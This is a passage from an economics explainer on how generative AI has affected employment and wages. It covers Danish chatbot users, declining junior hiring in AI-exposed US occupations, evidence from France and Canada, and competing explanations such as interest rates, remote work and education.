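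Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but they already did before chatbots existed. Since chatbots were released, users' earnings and hours have not changed relative to non-users', and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent two years after the release. The result is the same for daily users and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. 97.7 per cent of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

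Early-career employment also fell in several AI-exposed Danish occupations, but the workplaces that took up AI explain little, if any, of the fall. The share of early-career staff changed no differently at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than elsewhere, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 per cent of workplaces encourage use, so even a fall that large would account for 0.14 points of the 0.6-point national fall, or less than a quarter.

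In Fan's model, everyone in an occupation earns the same whether or not their own employer uses AI, so AI could lower pay across the whole occupation and a comparison of users with non-users would not show it. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that AI could do this only by changing how many people the adopting workplaces want to employ, and employment at those workplaces did not change. The 11 occupations they studied also kept a steady 20 per cent of all Danish hours and earnings.

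That is a good answer for AI in use, but not for AI that firms only expect. A company that stops hiring junior staff because it expects AI agents to do their work soon would count as a non-adopter, which would pull the estimate towards zero. The Danish records also stop in December 2024. In the American data, the gap for young workers grew from an average of about 13 percentage points in 2024 to 20 by mid-2026, which means much of the change came after the Danish study ended.

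Firms may also employ fewer people in one occupation and more in another. According to Ahn and Carollo's literature review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025) found lower demand for highly exposed occupations, but also found that productivity gains led firms to expand employment elsewhere. The net effect on employment was small. The evidence mostly concerns AI that predates chatbots, so it shows that this kind of absorption is possible but doesn't establish that generative AI has produced it.

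### France and Canada

French employers have adjusted much as American ones have. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent drop in junior hiring in office occupations.

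In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study found that young people were having more trouble getting hired but that AI was not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown in hiring would have this effect, because it hurts young people most in any occupation, as many are looking for their first job. But a general slowdown doesn't explain why young Americans gained jobs in less exposed occupations while losing them in exposed ones.

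### Are workers leaving exposed occupations?

So far, workers don't seem to be leaving AI-exposed occupations at a higher rate. In the ADP records, people switch between more and less exposed occupations about as often as before. Ahn and Carollo find that exposed workers now change employers less often, relative to others, while more of them report new activities within their current job. Revelio Labs attributes 90 per cent of the past year's change in work activities to changes within jobs rather than shifts between them.

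By December 2024, Danish chatbot users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4 per cent of a full-time job relative to non-users, mostly because more of them had changed occupation. Allowing for earlier trends reduces the estimate to 1.3 per cent. Many of those who switched became IT support staff or office clerks. The switchers' new occupations were on average better paid and more exposed to AI than their old ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

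This is roughly what Hosseini and Lichtinger's model of easier entry predicts, and the opposite of workers leaving exposed occupations. But Humlum and Vestergaard suggest another explanation, that people who have just started an unfamiliar job may find a chatbot especially useful. Their sample also includes only people who were in exposed occupations in 2024, so it misses anyone who had already left for care work or construction. To cover that gap, they followed everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. Staff at workplaces that went on to encourage AI use were no more likely than others to have changed occupation.

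Too few people are leaving for anyone to test yet whether, as Fan predicts, they will end up in similar, equally affected occupations. The nearest evidence is from the new graduates, some of whom took jobs in worse-paid sectors instead of other well-paid office work.

### The mix of occupations

If AI were moving large numbers of people between occupations, the share of workers in each occupation would be changing quickly. A common measure of this change is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier shares. For example, if 14 of the 100 clerks in an economy of 200 workers became carers, the measure would be 7 per cent.

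Researchers at Brookings and Yale University's Budget Lab found that the US mix of occupations was still broadly stable in the summer of 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Another Budget Lab analysis, cited by Ahn and Carollo, found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past. Both can be true because the mix had been changing slowly. Bivens and Zipperer calculate that the share of jobs shifting between occupations each decade has halved since the middle of the twentieth century.

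A stable occupational mix is consistent with the gap for young workers, because the measure is too coarse to detect it. The missing entry-level jobs in the ADP data equal about 12 per cent of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if every missing job had reappeared in another occupation, the overall mix would have changed by only about 1 per cent.

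### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and Google economists blamed those increases for the weak hiring, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on office work.

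The table shows how much of the gap remains after allowing for this and other explanations. It gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, for firms in the data since 2018. Standard errors are in brackets.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) |
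| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) |

Hiring after the pandemic is a second possible cause. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed, so a correction was likely. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. By November 2022 it had fallen back to its 2018–19 level. A correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years, and the total fall since mid-2020 is now about 30 points. Leaving out technology firms or computing occupations changes little, so the end of the technology companies' hiring boom can't be the whole cause either. Still, the relative decline started before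 ChatGPT was released, and whatever started it may have continued after 2022.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports that working from home may weaken the incentive to hire beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted the decline. The two teams used different data, and Lambert and Schindler defined junior workers by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age.

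The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to the same jobs. Only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the least exposed fifth. But young people have also lost ground in exposed on-site occupations, a group that includes bank tellers and receptionists, and remote work can't directly explain those losses.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap in half. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. The adjustment could also be removing part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed have shrunk while the least exposed have grown, which supports the second explanation. But with all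 three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points is 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could account for it.

### Does the gap exist outside one company's records?

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large official survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only 2.2 points in the survey, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The survey estimate is imprecise enough that the true gap could easily be zero.

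Within professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than unexposed ones. A 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey accounts for some of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at small firms that don't use ADP. For now, the 19 per cent figure describes large firms and is probably too high for the country as a whole.

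### A small shock so far

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI modestly. The same limits apply to wages. Suppose AI has taken over 2 per cent more of the work in exposed occupations than elsewhere. With σ = 1.34 and the low supply elasticity of 0.6 used earlier for the first few years, Fan's model implies a relative pay cut of about 1 per cent. The Danish study, the most precise of those on pay, can only rule out effects above 2 per cent. Fan's model would therefore predict flat wages in the data at today's level of AI use, so flat wages are little evidence of what would happen if firms used AI fifteen times as much.

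The way employers have adjusted so far also would not be enough for a much larger shock. Retirement alone would shrink an occupation by about 8 per cent in four years, while in Fan's scenario an average occupation loses about 30 per cent of its tasks in five. Long before that, employers would have to lay off experienced staff or cut their pay, and today's records show little sign of either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one possible early sign in California unemployment claims, where Benjamin Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations.
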